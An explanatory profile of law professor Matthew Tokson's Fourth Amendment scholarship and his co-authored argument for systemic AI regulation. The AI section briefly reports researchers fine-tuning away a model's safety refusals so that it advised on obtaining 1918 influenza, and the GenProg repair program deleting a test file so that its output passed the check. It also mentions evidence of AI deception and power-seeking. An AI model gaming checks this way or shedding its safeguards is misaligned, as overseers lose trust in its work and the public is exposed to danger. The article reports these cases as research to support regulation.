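# Matthew Tokson: Career and Work on the Fourth Amendment, Surveillance and AI Regulation

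## Who is Matthew Tokson, and how did he become a Fourth Amendment scholar?

Matthew Tokson is an American law professor at the University of Utah's S.J. Quinney College of Law. He studies the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and in particular how it applies when the police want data such as phone location records, browsing histories and email. His contributor page on Lawfare, a website about national security law, describes him as a leading expert in the field.

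Judges and lawyers have a practical reason to read Tokson. The Fourth Amendment dates from 1791, and courts have had to decide, one technology at a time, which digital records the police may collect without a warrant. His article *Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy* came up at oral argument in *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court case on phone location records. He has since written about artificial intelligence. He and two co-authors argue for regulating AI as a technology, and not only in its particular uses.

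### From Dartmouth to the Supreme Court

Tokson majored in government at Dartmouth College and graduated cum laude, according to the University of Utah. He then earned his law degree with high honors at the University of Chicago, where he was Executive Articles Editor of the law review. Students run most American law reviews, and articles editors help choose which professors' work to publish. In June 2008 he joined the Order of the Coif, an honor society for top law graduates.

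His interest in digital surveillance goes back almost to graduation. In May 2009 the *William & Mary Law Review* published Tokson's *The Content/Envelope Distinction in Internet Law*, on which parts of an online communication count as protected content and which count only as addressing, like the outside of an envelope. His second article on internet data, *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, was out by January 2011 and lists him as a Bigelow Fellow at Chicago, a teaching post for lawyers who hope to become professors. Both of these long articles came out before he reached the Supreme Court.

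He had also clerked for Judge A. Raymond Randolph of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In July 2011, the legal news site Above the Law's *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (2011) listed him among the incoming Supreme Court clerks, with an earlier clerkship under Randolph. Above the Law's *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (2012) counted Randolph among the judges with two former clerks at the Court that term. Of the 39 Supreme Court clerks that year, one came from Chicago.

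A Supreme Court clerk is usually a recent law graduate who spends a year working for one justice, reading petitions that ask the Court to take a case and writing memos on the cases it has taken. Tokson's year involved two justices. He appears on the 2011 list as the clerk of David Souter, who had already retired, but his own account of the job begins in Ruth Bader Ginsburg's office. This is probably because a sitting justice's chambers generally "adopts" a retired justice's clerk, who then gets to work on the Court's cases, as Above the Law described the following year.

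In January 2012, midway through that term, the Court decided a case in his area of interest, *United States v. Jones*. Investigators had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. All nine justices called this a search, but they disagreed about why. The majority relied on the fact that investigators had physically attached the device to the car. Ginsburg joined a separate opinion by Justice Samuel Alito that relied on the length of the tracking, reasoning that would apply equally if the police never touched the car. Clerks do not usually disclose which cases they handled, so Tokson's role in *Jones*, if any, is unknown.

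### Practice, teaching and Utah

Tokson also practiced law as a senior litigation associate in the Washington office of WilmerHale, a large firm, where he was in the criminal investigations group. He joined the District of Columbia bar in January 2013, so he most likely worked at the firm after his time at the Court.

Tokson next joined Northern Kentucky University's Salmon P. Chase College of Law. He arrived some time after 2012 and was on the faculty by the spring of 2016, when the school's alumni magazine profiled him for his work on what people know about their own privacy (Salmon P. Chase College of Law, 2016). In February of that year he moderated a panel at a Chase symposium on police interrogation, whose speakers included Paul Cassell, a former federal judge on the Utah faculty who would later be his colleague. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference gave Tokson its junior scholars award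 in May, and the Southeastern Association of Law Schools awarded him its call-for-papers prize in August.

By April 2019 Tokson was at the University of Utah, where the law school gave him its Early Career Faculty Award. He was an associate professor in 2020 and is now a full professor and director of the school's program in criminal law. According to the university, he also received a faculty service award in 2022 and was one of its top 25 researchers campus-wide in 2023. In September 2024 the university's president, Taylor Randall, named him a Presidential Scholar. The award provides $10,000 a year in research support for three years, according to S.J. Quinney College of Law's *Professor Matthew Tokson selected as University of Utah Presidential Scholar* (2024). He is also affiliated with Northeastern University's Center for Law, Innovation and Creativity.

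His areas of expertise at Utah are criminal law, criminal procedure and privacy, and he has added a course on the law of AI. He talks to reporters fairly often. The news items on his directory page, S.J. Quinney College of Law's *Matthew Tokson*, include his comments on a smart streetlights program, whether people with felony convictions may own guns, and the leak of a draft Supreme Court opinion.

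### Work outside surveillance

Some of his scholarship concerns how judges decide cases. The S.J. Quinney College of Law's *Research & Scholarship* lists two of his articles under this topic: *Judicial Resistance and Legal Change* (2015) and *Blank Slates* (2018). He also co-leads an interdisciplinary group that studies the psychological effects of incarceration.

His most personal publication is *Supreme Court Clerks and the Death Penalty* (2020), a short essay written for a symposium marking a century of Supreme Court clerks. Nearly every execution in the United States reaches the Court in some form, often as a request for a stay days or hours beforehand. The Court's administrative staff circulate a list of scheduled executions, and each chambers assigns a clerk to every case. The clerks read the request and recommend a ruling. Typically they all recommend denial, the justices unanimously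 deny the request, and the execution goes ahead.

Tokson's first such case came within days of his arrival. The prisoner made procedural arguments and did not claim to be innocent, and Tokson found no valid legal ground for a stay. Ginsburg would have abolished the death penalty if she could, but she followed the Court's precedents in individual cases, and Tokson based his recommendation on them. He writes that he told himself many times that day that he could not have changed the result. The essay ends the next morning, when Tokson is back at work on a memo and sees a notification on his screen that the execution is starting.

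He also gives a fairly restrained account of the policy dispute. He writes that the crimes were horrific and that, on an eye-for-an-eye view, the people who committed them deserved execution. But courts or governors had cleared 167 death row prisoners since 1973, compared with roughly 1,512 executions, and he thinks it overwhelmingly likely that states have executed innocent people. He reports that studies of deterrence have reached conflicting results, and that the question may be impossible to settle because executions are rare and murder rates fluctuate from year to year. Executions fell from 43 in 2011, when he started at the Court, to 25 in 2018, and he leaves open whether that decline will last.

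### The law, through one phone company's records

Tokson's other writing about surveillance assumes some knowledge of Fourth Amendment law, most of which can be explained with one example. Suppose a detective suspects a man of a string of robberies. The detective asks the man's phone company for records of the numbers he dialed and records of the cell towers his phone connected to, which show roughly where he was. The company hands them over, and the man never finds out.

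The Constitution applies here only if the detective has carried out a search, which in Fourth Amendment law means a government act that intrudes on an interest the amendment protects. If there was no search, the detective needs no particular reason for asking, though Congress or a state may impose its own rules. If there was a search, it had to be reasonable, which usually means the detective had to get a warrant first by showing a judge probable cause. Probable cause is a fair probability that the records contain evidence of a crime.

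For decades, the definition of a search was based on property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the government could tap a telephone without conducting a search, so long as its agents did not trespass. Tokson describes the resulting surveillance in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*. From 1941 to the mid-1960s, the FBI recorded as many as half a million conversations in operations against at least 13,500 people and organizations. Its agents listened to lawyers talking with clients and to several sitting Supreme Court justices.

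The Court changed course in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth to record a man placing bets. Although they had not trespassed on his property, the Court held that they had searched him. Later courts took what lawyers call the reasonable expectation of privacy test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion. Under this test, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. Physical intrusion on someone's property also still counts as a search, as *Jones* confirmed.

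The Court applied *Katz* to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where the police, without a warrant, had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect called from home. The Court found no search. It reasoned that phone users know the company's equipment handles the numbers they dial, so they give up that information voluntarily and take the risk that the company will pass it on. Three years earlier, the Court had said much the same about bank records. Under the resulting rule, called the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, so our detective can get the list of dialed numbers without a warrant.

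The location records are harder because the phone connects to nearby towers without the customer entering anything, and the company logs the connection. Before 2018, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether these records were private because they made opposite assumptions about what customers know, as Tokson showed in work that the Salmon P. Chase College of Law excerpted. The court covering Pennsylvania and New Jersey thought customers were probably unaware that companies stored their past locations, and so had not given up their privacy. The court covering Texas and Louisiana held that users know they convey their location when they make a call, and choose to call anyway.

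*Carpenter v. United States* settled that dispute. The FBI was investigating robberies of electronics and phone stores in Michigan and Ohio, and prosecutors obtained court orders for the phone records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, under a federal statute that required less than probable cause. The records gave 12,898 location points over 127 days, about a hundred a day, and placed his phone near several of the robberies. The Court held, by five votes to four with Ginsburg in the majority, that obtaining the records was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records.

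In *Carpenter*, Chief Justice John Roberts gave several reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. Months of location data reveal a person's family, political, religious and sexual associations. Customers also do not "share" this data in any ordinary sense, because a phone produces it automatically and carrying one is hardly optional in modern life. But Roberts kept the ruling narrow. It left the bank records case standing, along with *Smith*, so police can still get dialed numbers without a warrant. They need a warrant for seven days or more of location history, but the Court declined to say whether requesting a shorter period would also be a search. It also took no position on tracking a phone in real time or asking a company for every phone that connected to one tower.

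If the detective does not get a required warrant, the usual remedy is the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using unconstitutionally obtained evidence to prove guilt at trial. The modern Court says the rule exists to deter police misconduct, and it has therefore created a large exception for good faith. Prosecutors may still use the evidence if the police reasonably relied on a warrant or on the law as it then stood, because punishing an honest mistake would not deter anyone. The exception often matters in cases involving new technology, because when a defendant first establishes that a technique is a search, the officers who used it will often have had good reason to think it was not.

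Carpenter was one of those defendants. His case went back to the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, which ruled in 2019 that the FBI had relied in good faith on the statute then in force. The court therefore allowed the location records as evidence and upheld his convictions.

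## What has he found and argued about privacy in digital data?

The Court decided *Smith v. Maryland* on an assumption about what phone users know. In *Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2016), the article that came up at the *Carpenter* argument, Tokson criticizes basing decisions on what people know. He argues that judges have no reliable way to find out what the public knows about a technology, and that the appeals courts that split over cell phone location records were largely guessing. Some people also know far more than others. The problem gets worse with time, because as people learn about a form of surveillance, they can no longer claim to expect privacy from it. The police would then gain power simply because their methods had become well known.

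In *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2020), Tokson looked for a replacement for knowledge in the factors that seemed to influence the Supreme Court's decisions in search cases. He proposed three principles: how intimate the place or thing under surveillance is, how much information the government collects, and how little the surveillance costs. Cost matters because the police use stakeouts sparingly when each one ties up officers for days, but only the law limits how often they request someone's location history, which takes a few minutes.

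*Carpenter* fits these principles fairly well, and Chief Justice Roberts mentioned the low cost of the tracking. But he also kept voluntariness as a consideration from the older cases and did not say how much any of these considerations should count in future cases.

### What courts did with *Carpenter*

Tokson hand-coded all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter v. United States* between June 2018 and March 2021 to see how judges interpreted the decision. The *Harvard Law Review* published the results as *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022). Many of the judgments reveal little about what counts as a search. According to Tokson's summary for Lawfare, *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (2021), courts applied *Carpenter* substantively to a search question in 399 of them and gave a yes-or-no answer in 217.

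In 129 of those 217 decisions, the court discussed at least one consideration from Roberts's opinion. Courts discussed the amount of data in 116 decisions and its revealing nature in 93, and both correlated strongly with the outcome. In 61 decisions, they discussed whether the person had disclosed the data voluntarily, which also correlated significantly with the outcome and counted against the defendant in 82.6 percent of those cases. These three considerations are now known as the *Carpenter* factors. Courts seldom mentioned the cost of surveillance, though it tended to matter when they did. The number of people a technique exposes had almost no effect, and several courts expressly refused to consider it.

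*United States v. Trice* shows how a court applies one factor, the amount of data collected. Police officers hid a camera near the door of a suspect's apartment and recorded four short clips over six hours. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati found that the camera had captured far less than the months of tracking in *Carpenter* and ruled that there was no search.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Judges rarely discussed every factor. They addressed the ones that influenced their reasoning and often ignored the others, even those that might have supported the same result. The data would show the same pattern if judges decided cases on instinct and then picked the most helpful arguments. The sample is also skewed, as in most Fourth Amendment research, because the people who litigate these questions are mostly defendants against whom the police found something. The *Harvard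 Law Review* did not independently check the coding.

Lower courts disagreed about how far *Carpenter* reaches, though almost none criticized it openly. In 29 of the 217 decisions (13.4 percent), the court applied a strong version of the third-party doctrine that Tokson considers arguably in tension with the ruling. He says some judges may have deliberately misread *Carpenter*, but he finds inertia an unsurprising reaction to a major legal change, and the share of such decisions fell over time. Some of them may also be correct, since *Carpenter* did not overrule *Smith*. In a blog post, *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States*, Tokson adds that state courts were more receptive to privacy claims than federal courts were. He tentatively suggests that state judges had less experience with the old doctrine and so were more open to the new one. The party of the president who appointed a judge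 did not correlate with the result.

### From a description to a test

In *The Carpenter Test as a Transformation of Fourth Amendment Law* (2023), Tokson argues that courts should adopt the three factors as a formal test and weigh them against each other, with none decisive on its own. He has the most doubts about voluntariness, though courts use it often. Dating apps and DNA services are optional, yet they collect some of the most intimate data there is. *Inescapable Surveillance* (2021) also points out that a technology most people can avoid may be a necessity for others. A disabled person who lives far from a bus line may have no way to travel except a ride-sharing app. Residents of majority-Black neighborhoods often rely on these apps too, partly because they face more discrimination from traditional taxis. If voluntariness decided cases by itself, these people would have less constitutional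 protection than someone who owns a car.

If the police aimed a camera on a utility pole at a man's front door for three months, they would collect far more footage than the four clips in *Trice*. It would reveal who visits him, who stays the night and when the house is empty. Voluntariness is harder to assess. He has handed nothing to a company, but he does walk out of his door in view of the street, and a prosecutor would argue that any neighbor could have watched him. A court using Tokson's test would probably find a search, because the amount of footage and what it reveals both point strongly that way, and voluntariness is at best mixed.

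Under this approach, nobody can tell the officers on which day the camera became a search. Tokson accepts this drawback. In *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* (2026), he writes that forty seconds of video of the area around a home might not meaningfully infringe anyone's privacy, while forty years of it would, and that a rule clear enough to guide the police in virtually every case may protect privacy badly. He adds that the good-faith exception already makes allowance for officers facing a hard question. This argument is slightly awkward for him, since he has spent much of the last few years arguing that courts use the exception far too often.

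### Searches without a remedy

Tokson's objection to the good-faith exception began with his surprise at how often courts relied on it. Of the 399 cases in which courts applied *Carpenter* substantively, they resolved 144, or 36.1 percent, on good faith without deciding whether there had been a search. Most of these involved the collection of location records without a warrant, which *Carpenter* had declared unconstitutional. Tokson expected the proportion to fall as courts finished hearing cases from older investigations, but it was still roughly 30 percent in 2020 and 2021.

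That figure comes from the aftermath of one unusually disruptive decision. To measure the exception more generally, Tokson and Michael Gentithes, a law professor at the University of Akron, examined over 5,500 cases for *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (2025). In more than 1,100 of them, a court substantively addressed a Fourth Amendment motion to suppress evidence. Courts discussed the exception in more than one in six suppression cases and applied it in more than one in eight, and its use seems to be growing. In nearly 30 percent of the decisions that applied it, the court made no Fourth Amendment ruling. These counts leave out defendants who never filed a motion because they expected to lose on good faith.

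The Supreme Court created the good-faith exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984), where officers had searched homes and cars under a warrant that a judge should not have issued. The Court reasoned that excluding the evidence would not deter police misconduct, would keep the truth from the jury and might free guilty people. Three years later it extended the exception to officers who had relied on an unconstitutional statute.

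Tokson and Gentithes think this reasoning misjudges the incentives, because the Court pictures one officer making an honest mistake, while police departments and prosecutors can plan. When a new surveillance tool appears, they can look for an old statute that arguably covers it, collect as much data as possible, and keep using that data in court even after a judge declares the practice unconstitutional. Police in several cases did something close to this when they got phone location records under a statute meant for email surveillance. Judges can also skip the constitutional question, so a doubtful practice may go on for years without a ruling.

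The count of court decisions shows how often courts use the exception, but not whether it makes police adopt new tools faster. The exception does give them an incentive to do so, but departments also buy technology because it solves crimes, and they might behave much the same way under a stricter rule. Tokson and Gentithes would keep a much narrower version of the exception, since they accept that some of its uses are compatible with a well-enforced Fourth Amendment.

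### Buying the data

The police can also avoid the warrant requirement by buying records from data brokers. These companies collect location histories and web browsing logs, mostly for marketing, and many government agencies have bought them since *Carpenter*. Tokson argues in *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) that these purchases are searches. He reasons that if people have Fourth Amendment rights in their location records, the government intrudes on those rights when it acts to get the records, whether by court order or by purchase.

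Tokson answers two objections. The first is that phone users agreed to the collection when they set up their apps. He replies that the permission screens explain very little and that people accept whatever they must to make an app work. Apps account for roughly 85 percent of the time people spend on smartphones, so treating a tap on "allow" as a waiver would remove protection from most of what a phone records. The second objection is that the government should be free to buy what any company can buy. He replies that the public does not in practice see or use this data, even though it is for sale.

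Few courts have ruled on these purchases. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, sees this as a sign that the practice is not yet a major concern. Tokson says there are few cases because agencies work hard to keep the purchases out of court documents, and because some vendors' contracts forbid the government from mentioning them in legal proceedings.

### The dispute with Orin Kerr

Tokson and Kerr disagree about more than purchases. Tokson's *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* reviews Kerr's book *The Digital Fourth Amendment* (2025), and its criticism is fairly severe. Still, the disagreement is friendly. Tokson calls Kerr America's leading Fourth Amendment scholar and thanks him for comments on the review.

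Kerr starts from an analogy to houses, which police need a warrant to look inside but can watch from the street. He would likewise protect the contents of an email as "inside" information and leave most other data, such as addresses and locations, unprotected as "outside" information. When technology dramatically changes how much power the police have, he would let courts change the rule to restore roughly the earlier balance, tightening it if the police have gained power and loosening it if they have lost some. He calls this equilibrium-adjustment.

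Tokson objects that this combination can justify almost any result. A court facing a new technology either applies the old rule (analogy) or makes a new one (adjustment), and Kerr's theory fits both. The choice depends on whether the technology is "transformative" enough, which Kerr describes as an intuitive judgment. Tokson's best evidence is Kerr's treatment of *Carpenter*. Kerr presents the case as an example of equilibrium-adjustment and explains at length why constant location tracking goes far beyond what police could once do by following a suspect. But he also thinks the Court decided the case wrongly, because the location data was too imprecise to justify adjusting, and he does not specify how precise it would need to be.

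In the review, Tokson also disagrees with Kerr's conclusions. Kerr would extend *Carpenter* to a new kind of data only if it has no predigital equivalent, reveals private information that is unlikely to be of legitimate interest to the state, and was essentially unavoidable to disclose. The only example in the book that meets all three conditions is a log of the websites someone has visited. Ride-sharing records don't, partly because taxi drivers used to keep paper logbooks. Kerr is unsure about Google searches, since a person might feel able to take part in modern society without them. On purchased data, Kerr compares the company selling it to a roommate, who can let the police into a shared apartment. Tokson thinks a data broker is more like a landlord, who owns the apartment but generally cannot consent to a search of it. He would rather drop the apartment comparisons and ask whether the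 government is obtaining protected data.

Tokson finds Kerr much more persuasive on physical devices. Border officers have traditionally been able to search luggage without any suspicion, to enforce customs and immigration law and to stop contraband. Kerr shows that these reasons have little to do with the files on a citizen's phone, and would require probable cause to search them. Kerr would also let police with a warrant search an entire hard drive, but bar them from using evidence of other crimes that they happen to find. Tokson praises both proposals, as well as Kerr's practical style, which gives judges answers they can use without adopting a grand theory.

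Kerr's case rests largely on that practicality. He devotes a chapter to the difficulties of the mosaic theory, the idea that collecting a lot of data can be a search even when collecting a little of the same data is not. An officer needs to know in advance whether to get a warrant, and a rule that depends on how long the surveillance lasts gives poor guidance. Tokson calls the chapter especially strong, but replies that weighing privacy against the needs of the police offers "no less constraint" than Kerr's method. That is a modest defense if Kerr's method permits almost anything. Tokson makes a better argument in the 2023 article, where he says that the answer is clear when all three *Carpenter* factors point the same way, and that even when they conflict, judges have less room to disagree than they did under *Katz* alone.

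### *Chatrie* and the factors

The Court soon had a case in which the factors could conflict, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, apparently talking on a cell phone as he approached. With no suspect, the police got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to search its location records for phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them an hour of anonymous data on 19 users. The officers then asked for two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for nine of those users, and finally for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

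Tokson and 13 other scholars signed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law & Technology and Fourth Amendment Scholars*, a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Chatrie. In it, Butler, Iorio and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cited five of Tokson's articles. They urged the Court to use the three factors and argued that all three favored Chatrie. Kerr filed his own brief.

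On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, relied heavily on how revealing the data was. Google's records placed a phone within about 20 meters and could indicate which floor of a building someone was on, while the records in *Carpenter* placed a phone only within an area of an eighth of a square mile or more. Google also logged the phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*.

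Kagan also rejected the government's argument that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on, often warning them that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would track them. More broadly, she wrote that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. Tokson had long made a similar argument about app permissions.

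Kagan departed from Tokson's test on the amount of data. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, which is a serious argument under a test that weighs amount. Kagan answered that an intrusion has never had to pass a certain threshold before the Fourth Amendment applies. The police had chosen their two hours from a database of everyone's movements, so the intrusion was not small just because they ended up with little data. The ruling therefore protects phone location records more than Tokson's factors require. Its implications are less clear for the camera on the utility pole, where there is no existing database and the case for a search depends on how long the police watch. If duration never matters, a court might have to rule either that the first minute of watching is a search or that the whole three months is not.

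Justice Samuel Alito's dissent tests Tokson's claim that the factors constrain judges. Alito compared the case with *Carpenter* on duration, comprehensiveness and voluntariness, nearly the same factors Tokson lists, and concluded that there was no search. He reasoned that two hours was short, the circle centered on a public place, and most Google account holders had never turned the feature on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who does not dispute *Carpenter*, agreed with him on this. The scholars' brief had used similar considerations to reach the opposite conclusion, so sharing a set of questions was not enough to settle a close case.

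None of the opinions in *Chatrie* cites Tokson. The majority cites Kerr's brief twice, on whether geofence warrants work and on how specific a warrant must be, although it rejected his view that such data is unprotected. Butler and colleagues point to a lower-court case, *State v. Diaw* (2024), in which an Ohio appeals court expressly adopted the three factors as a test. This does not by itself prove Tokson's influence, because any court could have taken the factors directly from *Carpenter*.

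The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held that the later stages were unconstitutional, because the warrant let the officers choose whom to investigate further. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The trial judge had also found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie again.

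Google moved these records onto users' devices in 2025 and can no longer answer such warrants, but many other apps still collect location data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* lists several open questions, including whether police may demand the names of everyone who searched for a particular phrase. The Court also did not say whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data from a broker.

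## How did he come to AI, and why does he want it regulated as a technology?

Seven years before *Carpenter*, in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, Tokson asked whether people disclose an email to anyone when only their provider's computers process it. Courts had begun to treat those computers like human beings without discussing the issue. He argued that people lose no privacy when only automated systems handle their data, so the third-party doctrine should not remove Fourth Amendment protection from that data. He also found from survey evidence that internet users distinguish sharply between a person reading their email and a machine scanning it.

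In that article, Tokson argued that the danger to privacy begins when a person looks at the data. By 2024 he was much more concerned about the machines themselves, and he and two co-authors wrote that AI systems able to infer personal details from metadata threaten privacy simply by existing. The two views are compatible because equipment that delivers an email, unlike these AI systems, does not draw conclusions about the sender for someone else to act on.

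Tokson's teaching also turned to AI. Wilcox (2025) reported for the university in *Law of artificial intelligence* that he taught a cyberlaw seminar at Utah before starting one on AI law in January 2025. The new seminar covers liability for autonomous devices, discrimination by algorithms, intellectual property, autonomous weapons and existential risk. Most of the grade depends on a research paper of at least 7,000 words, and university policy forbids students to write it with AI. Tokson admits that this is ironic, and he relies on the honor system because AI-written text is no longer obvious.

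He explained his own worry to Wilcox by comparing AI to a more capable species. Humans dominate the planet's ecosystems, and species that compete with them for resources tend to do badly. The comparison depends on AI competing with people. Animals compete because evolution favored the ones that secured food and territory, and AI has no such history. The usual reason to expect competition anyway is instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and self-preservation would be useful to an autonomous system for almost any goal. Tokson and his co-authors conceded in 2024 that there was relatively little evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time, but they thought the evidence of deception was stronger.

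### The case for systemic regulation

Those co-authors are Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Albert Lin of the University of California, Davis. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) calls for rules that apply to AI as a technology, from research and design onward, as well as to its particular applications. In 2023 an IBM executive urged Congress to regulate only the applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The three professors call this approach myopic.

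Arbel and colleagues open with an experiment by researchers at MIT. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training a language model with safeguards against dangerous requests, and the model refused to help a user obtain live 1918 influenza virus. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon. But the experiment shows why the timing of regulation matters, because a company cannot recall copies of a model it has published.

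They give four reasons for regulating the technology itself. First, many risks arise wherever anyone uses AI. Systems trained on past decisions tend to repeat the discrimination in them, and a highly capable autonomous system would be hard to predict or understand. Second, passing a separate law for each harm would be slow and costly, and would leave gaps. Third, developers of general-purpose systems cannot control what other people do with them, especially since copying a model is cheap and running it leaves little trace. Users downloaded one language model, BERT, 38 million times in February 2024 alone. Fourth, AI capabilities sometimes improve suddenly and unexpectedly, and regulators who review whole systems may catch a harm that no legislator foresaw.

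The argument about copying is the strongest of these. Discrimination is a weaker example, because the harm occurs when an employer or a bank uses a system to make decisions, and a law on hiring or lending can address that use. Arbel and colleagues accept that such targeted laws are often appropriate but think they are not enough.

The larger risks come from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue their goals in ways that respect human interests. Arbel and colleagues compare it to writing a contract. Someone who hires a house painter has to specify what to paint and everything to leave alone, including the windows and the cat, and no such list is ever complete. Researchers ran into this problem with GenProg, an automated software-repair program. They instructed it to ensure that a program's output did not differ from the contents of a test file, and it deleted the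 file.

Lawyers know this kind of failure well. Wells Fargo, for example, rewarded employees for the number of accounts customers opened, and the employees opened millions of fake ones. Arbel and colleagues think lawyers' experience with such failures lets them contribute to a debate that technologists have dominated.

They also refuse to take sides in the debate over whether to worry about the harm AI already does or about human extinction. Regulators who screen algorithms for bias would have a better chance of spotting a dangerous system, and people worried about extinction might support a general law that also deals with discrimination and privacy. Arbel and colleagues do not think a large-scale calamity is likely, and they think an existential catastrophe is even less likely.

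### What they propose

Their central proposal is a licensing system in which a firm would need a regulator's approval before developing a new AI system or using one in a new context. The firm might have to justify the system on grounds such as safety, accuracy and nondiscrimination. This advance oversight would cover the system's architecture, objectives, training, testing and release.

They want regulators involved this early because serious errors can happen during training. In one training run at OpenAI, a coding bug reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce the text its human raters liked least, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident.

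Arbel and colleagues would set stricter limits on developing some kinds of AI, or ban it, including systems that improve themselves recursively, rewrite their own source code or control a wide range of physical tools. They would also restrict the open release of powerful models but allow it for smaller, vetted ones. Since companies have more incentive to make AI capable than safe, the law could require them to spend significant resources on alignment research, and governments would fund more of it through grants.

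Courts would also have a role. A lawsuit can bring a dangerous system to public attention before a legislature acts, and the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test their products. One option is strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove the developer was careless. Arbel and colleagues add that courts should keep sensitive technical details out of public filings.

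For international regulation, they suggest registries of developers, shared technical standards and eventually binding treaties. One possible model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They concede that AI would be harder to police than nuclear material held by states, because private companies also develop AI and the work leaves a smaller physical trace. The professors reject the argument that the United States should wait for its rivals, partly because China and the European Union were already regulating AI more actively.

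These are principles rather than a draft law, and the licensing proposal is very broad as it stands. Read literally, it could require a small business to get approval before using a chatbot for a new purpose. Arbel and colleagues set no threshold of size or capability, no deadline for the regulator's decision and no procedure for appeals.

### The maximin argument

If a calamity is unlikely, it is not obvious that governments should slow down a useful technology to prevent one. Arbel and colleagues first give an ordinary cost-benefit answer. Society already licenses nuclear reactors and restricts research on deadly viruses, and it would gain more from AI if it avoided the worst outcomes. Their more distinctive argument relies on maximin, a decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends precautions against catastrophes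 whose probability nobody can calculate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the good and bad outcomes of AI.
2. If governments leave AI unregulated, one plausible outcome is a catastrophe.
3. If governments regulate AI systemically, the worst plausible outcome is less bad.
4. When probabilities are unknown and a catastrophe is possible, governments should choose the option with the best worst case.

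Governments should therefore regulate AI systemically. The table below illustrates the choice with invented numbers for the gains and losses to society.

| | AI proves controllable | AI proves dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave AI unregulated | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Regulate AI systemically | +60 | −50 | −50 |

Under maximin, only the last column matters, so the government regulates. To maximize expected value, it would multiply each payoff by its probability and add up each row. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI proves dangerous, leaving it unregulated is worth −10 and regulating it is worth 49, so the government would regulate under either rule. At 1 percent, leaving it unregulated is worth 89 and regulating it about 59, so the government would regulate only under maximin. Regulating has the higher expected value when the chance of danger is above about 4 percent.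 Under maximin, the government regulates at any probability, however small, as long as the table includes the catastrophe.

Critics object to exactly this. Maximin ignores how likely the catastrophe is, and it also ignores the 40 points that society gives up if AI would have been controllable anyway. Arbel and colleagues have four replies, mostly about the lost benefits:

- Many of the benefits come with harms attached, such as economic growth that puts people out of work, and regulation is not a ban.
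- Avoiding extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains, because human existence is already very valuable and people will go on innovating without super-capable AI.
- Governments could relax the rules in an emergency, for instance if an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity.
- There is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, and future generations can still choose to speed up.

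The reply about emergencies is the least convincing, since a country may not be able to develop in a few months what it has held back for years. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this problem and answer that a marginal gain in preparedness cannot justify having no regulation. Their points about extinction are stronger, but they don't depend on maximin. If extinction is far worse than −1,000, an expected-value calculation can use a larger loss. At −10,000, regulation has the higher expected value whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.4 percent.

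The replies are weaker on the complaint about probabilities. Arbel and colleagues limit the rule to "plausible" worst cases, which excludes absurd scenarios, but deciding what is plausible requires at least a rough sense of how likely it is.

The third premise has a more serious problem. If regulators sometimes fail, a catastrophe is possible with or without regulation, so the worst outcome is −1,000 in both rows and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The expected-value calculation hardly changes. If regulators fail to prevent one catastrophe in ten, the crossover rises from about 4 percent to 4.5 percent.

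In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare essay, Tokson (2024) states the test differently, defending regulation that "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". This version is more sensible, but it concerns how likely the worst case is rather than how bad it is. His argument for regulation would probably be stronger without maximin.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

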